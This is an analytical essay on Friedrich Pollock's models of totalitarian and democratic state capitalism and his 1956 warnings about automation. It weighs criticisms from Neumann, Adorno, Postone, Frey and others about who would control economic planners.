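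Pollock expected the engineers to be willing officers, because he thought they had a will to power of their own. This was quite a change from 1929, when the number of engineers in charge of Soviet planning had not troubled him. A claim about the motives of a whole profession is hard to test, but his argument doesn't need it, because engineers who only wanted efficient factories could still build a system that a few people control.

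Other writers had also predicted rule by experts. Homs mentions the American theorist James Burnham, who argued in the early 1940s that a "managerial society" was replacing capitalism. Burnham regarded the Soviet Union, the country with the most planning, as the most advanced example. In 1956, Pollock instead saw the danger in automation without a plan. He thought planners could prevent a dependent majority from forming by matching the pace of automation to the supply of new jobs and training people for them.

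But a general staff could use the same computers as the planners. Suppose planners automate ten engine plants and have to find work for 2,000 people. They need records of what each person can do and the authority to decide where new jobs will open. Officials with both can also give critics the worst jobs, or make a rebellious town wait years for its new factory. A private carmaker can dismiss a troublesome worker, but it usually can't stop every other employer from hiring him.

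### The two forms of state capitalism

Pollock had examined this problem most fully fifteen years earlier, in *State Capitalism* (1941, reprinted 1978). He presented state capitalism as a model, built from tendencies he saw in Europe and to some extent in America, and admitted serious doubt about whether it existed or could exist. In the model, a general plan directs production, consumption, saving and investment. Prices and private property can survive, but the government overrules them whenever they conflict with the plan. Owners who don't manage their companies merely receive an income that the government fixes.

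This economy could take a totalitarian or a democratic form. Pollock thought Nazi Germany had come closest to the totalitarian form, and he knew of no country that had tried the democratic one.

| | Totalitarian form | Democratic form |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the state | A new ruling group of top managers, officials, officers, party leaders and powerful owners | The people |
| Who directs production and investment | The state | The state |
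| Employment | Full | Full |
| Living standards | Rulers may deliberately hold them down | Can keep rising |

The table shows that little of the difference is economic. Pollock explained that planners would take care of displaced workers by allowing for a constant reserve when planning the labour supply, and he did not limit this to democracies. A dictatorship could therefore solve technological unemployment, the problem that worried him most in 1956, and still leave a small elite in command.

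The social structure of the totalitarian form also looks much like the later general staff. A ruling group makes the decisions, and most other people are employees who must obey. The state fixes their wages, makes work compulsory and organises their leisure. Pollock attributed this hierarchy to a planned economy in 1941, but in 1956 he expected something similar from an unplanned one. The two views are compatible if he thought that market failure would eventually bring a small group to power, and that this group would then do its own planning. He came close to saying this in 1941, when he argued that nobody could restore the nineteenth-century free market and that trying to do so might clear the way for totalitarianism.

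He also thought that people's motives would change. In a market economy, people deal with each other as buyers and sellers, and profit drives the economy. Under state capitalism, he argued, they meet as "commander or commanded", and the pursuit of power replaces the pursuit of profit. Managers can still earn large rewards for good results, but members of the ruling group care most about keeping and extending the group's power and their own, because their rank now depends more on politics than on property.

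For the same reason, Pollock said the real problem of a planned society was political. Someone has to decide which needs come first, how long people should work, and how much of the output they should consume rather than invest. If new equipment makes an engine plant more productive, society could make more engines, shorten the working week, or move some workers to a tank factory. A computer can calculate the cost of each choice, but it can't determine whose wishes should prevail.

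Pollock suspected that totalitarian rulers would choose tanks over a higher standard of living. Higher living standards would give people more leisure, skill and opportunity for critical thinking, and he believed that revolutions began among people who were relatively well off. He concluded that a totalitarian state could not survive either mass unemployment or mass prosperity, and so could not last in a peaceful world.

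The 1956 projection has no such weak point, because plentiful goods keep the majority content. Horkheimer and Adorno had argued in the 1940s that people can become more powerless and pliable as they receive more goods. If they were right, automatic factories would let an elite keep people obedient for a long time by supplying them with goods at little cost. Who controls the planners is therefore a more urgent question than it was in the 1941 model.

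### Who would control the planners?

Pollock set one requirement for the democratic form. The people must control the state, through institutions that prevent officials from turning their administrative positions into instruments of power. He did not describe these institutions. He declined to build a model of the democratic form because nobody had tried it and discussion of it had barely begun, and he left a list of questions instead:

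- How can the majority, rather than a small minority, be sure of controlling the state?
- How can a society prevent state, industrial and party officials from abusing their enormous power?
- How can people keep their political liberty after losing economic liberty?
- What could replace the motives that now set people against each other?
- How can a society remove its deepest conflicts, so that discontented groups don't ally with officials to dominate the majority?

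He also asked whether the democratic form could last, or whether it was only a phase leading to total oppression or to the end of what remained of capitalism. These are good questions, but someone who fears a general staff needs at least partial answers to them before giving a planning office control of the economy.

In Pollock's model, consumers would still buy goods at changing prices, so planners could see when people wanted more shoes and fewer radios. But Pollock noted that these signals could not force the planners to respond. A small firm that ignores its customers loses money and may close, whereas a planning office can carry on. Voters would have to make the planners respond, and an election every few years is a crude way to do that unless voters can also see the planners' figures and compare rival plans.

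Adorno disliked the essay for a related reason. In a letter to Horkheimer in June 1941, he complained that Pollock assumed a society full of conflict could have an economy without it. This was not entirely fair, since Pollock described the planning board as an arena of struggle among forces it could not control. Still, most of Pollock's reasoning assumes that a general plan already exists, so it skips the stage at which people fight over its contents.

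In *Rethinking Capitalism with Friedrich Pollock, Franz Neumann, and the Frankfurt School*, the law professor Harcourt (2020) suggests that Pollock was vague because he wrote the essay in exile at Columbia University, where the Institute's hosts were anti-communist and its position was insecure. Harcourt thinks "democratic state capitalism" was a cautious name for a planned economy under social-democratic control, in which capitalists would no longer have a function. That may well explain the name, but not the missing institutions, because a proposal for parliamentary control of planners would hardly have alarmed Americans.

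The 1956 book does not seem to fill the gap. In Frey's discussion of Pollock's work on automation, the closest thing to a safeguard is education. In the revised edition of 1964, Pollock wanted schools to help people develop their own interests and organise their free time around them. Such an education might make people harder to pacify with propaganda, which fits his earlier view that leisure and skill encourage critical thinking. But they would still need a way to dismiss a planner or overturn a decision.

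### Neumann's objections

Franz Neumann, a lawyer and one of Pollock's colleagues at the Institute, rejected the concept of "state capitalism". In *Behemoth*, his 1942 study of Nazi Germany, he called the term a contradiction in itself. Fleck and de Caux explain in *Pollock y los frankfurtianos* that many Marxists would have agreed, because they understood capitalism as a system in which some people dominate others mainly through the economy. On this view, if political command has replaced economic power, capitalism should be over.

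Pollock could reply that he never claimed the state would own everything. He kept the word "capitalism" because the system grew out of private capitalism, profit still played a significant role in it, and it was not socialism. These are reasonable grounds for the label, but they leave his idea of capitalism rather loose.

Neumann's factual objection is more serious. Cook's *Adorno on late capitalism* summarises his evidence that private owners in Nazi Germany had kept their property and much of their control over capital. Neumann called the system "totalitarian monopoly capitalism" because large companies still pursued profit but needed a totalitarian state to secure it. He did concede that everything now depended on who controlled the state.

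If Neumann was right that concentrated private business helped to produce the German dictatorship, his argument supports Pollock's later warning about leaving automation to the market. But Harcourt quotes Neumann's view that democratic planning would add "the monopoly of economic coercion to the monopoly of political coercion", meaning that a government that already controls the police would also control people's livelihoods.

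The best reply is that large companies already have coercive economic power, and that voters can at least remove a government. This argument is somewhat persuasive in a town with a single big employer, but less so where workers can choose between several. How the planners move people around also matters. In Pollock's model, they could attract workers with higher pay, which leaves people freer than a direct order would, although no employer could offer more than the official rate. A democratic plan would probably also need to guarantee everyone the right to refuse or leave a job.

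### Would the factories change?

The social theorist Moishe Postone thought Pollock had mistaken the market for capitalism itself. As Fleck and de Caux explain his argument, the market is only one way to distribute what a society produces, and a planning office is another. Capitalism is also a way of producing. Capitalist factories serve the growth of an abstract kind of wealth, which Marx called value and measured in labour time, and they serve people's needs only indirectly. Planners who took over the factories and kept pursuing that growth would change how goods are distributed but leave the work much as it was.

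If a ministry judges every engine plant by its output per worker, managers will speed up the line and get rid of slow workers, much as they would for a private owner. Postone's criticism is strong if planners keep such targets. But planners can change a target, while a company in a competitive market fails if it ignores its costs for long. Pollock included the length of the working day among the decisions a planned society would have to make. So Postone gives good reason to think planning is not enough, but he does not give good reason to think it makes no difference.

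Homs, who follows Postone, has a further reason for rejecting Pollock's view of automation as a neutral tool. He considers modern technology inseparable from capitalism. If so, machines designed to replace labour may keep workers powerless no matter who owns them.

Frey disagrees and defends the distinction between a machine and the society that uses it. In his view, a robot that can do someone's job threatens people only because they must sell their labour to live. He refines this argument with the work of the philosopher Andrew Feenberg, a student of Marcuse. Feenberg considers basic elements such as levers and electric circuits fairly neutral, but argues that designers combine them to suit whoever dominates society. Since the bias comes from society, people can change it by changing who takes part in the design.

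This account seems to fit the planners' computers better than the view that they are neutral or the view that they inevitably lead to authoritarian rule. Engineers could build a system that sends every factory's figures to one office and shows workers only their instructions. They could also build one that publishes the figures and lets a town, a union or an opposition party work out an alternative plan. The two systems might use nearly identical machines, but the first system would suit a general staff much better.

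Frey points out that public control of technology has its own dangers. In the Soviet Union, Stalin backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, whose mistaken theories became official policy while the state persecuted scientists who disagreed. Feenberg therefore opposes political control over the content of science. Voters and parliaments can decide what a plan should achieve, but they need experts who can safely tell them if the plan won't work.

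### Power without a general staff

Pollock was wrong that free markets could not return. Fleck and de Caux argue that events since the 1980s have removed whatever plausibility his model had. Governments deregulated finance, loosened labour protections and cut social security, and multinational companies outgrew the control of individual states. Economic pressures again constrained politics, whereas Pollock had expected politics to direct the economy.

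This is a strong objection to the 1941 essay as a forecast, but a weaker one to the 1956 warning. According to Fleck and de Caux, automation and a surplus of labour have weakened workers' bargaining power, and with it their political influence. They also think democracy has suffered, as debt limits what governments can do and unions lose strength. The workers they describe resemble Pollock's dependent majority, except that no general staff commands them.

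The philosopher Jürgen Habermas, a later member of the Frankfurt School, described a milder kind of rule by experts in 1968. He argued that governments increasingly treated politics as the technical task of keeping the economy stable, so that citizens no longer debated what politics was for. This can happen without anyone seizing power, and a planning office could easily make it worse by presenting its choices as the results of a calculation.

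Frey reports evidence of another way automation could lead to authoritarian politics. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig studied fourteen Western European countries between 1993 and 2016. People more exposed to industrial robots were less likely to have permanent contracts, less satisfied with democracy and less confident that they had any political influence. Exposure also increased support for nationalist and radical-right parties. This pressure comes from voters who feel powerless, whereas Pollock expected it to come from technicians at the top. The evidence is limited because robots are only one kind of automation, but it supports Pollock's view that automation's effects on workers can endanger democracy.

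It also suggests that any remedy should give people more power over their own working lives. Frey takes from Pollock the idea that society has to change the economic conditions under which automation happens, and he proposes policies that might give them that power. He wants governments to support wages, turn higher productivity into shorter hours, and invest in automation in return for a share of the profits, which would go to the public. He also favours stronger unions and more say for employees in how their companies are run.

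Frey calls his calculations illustrative, and he does not provide a constitution for a planned economy. But his proposals have an advantage over Pollock's overall plan. A worker with a secure income, free time and a strong union is better able to resist an employer or a government, and these reforms don't require a single office to direct the whole economy. They would also be a good test of any larger plan, because planners who could not tolerate independent unions or workers who turn down the jobs they offer would already be acting like a general staff.
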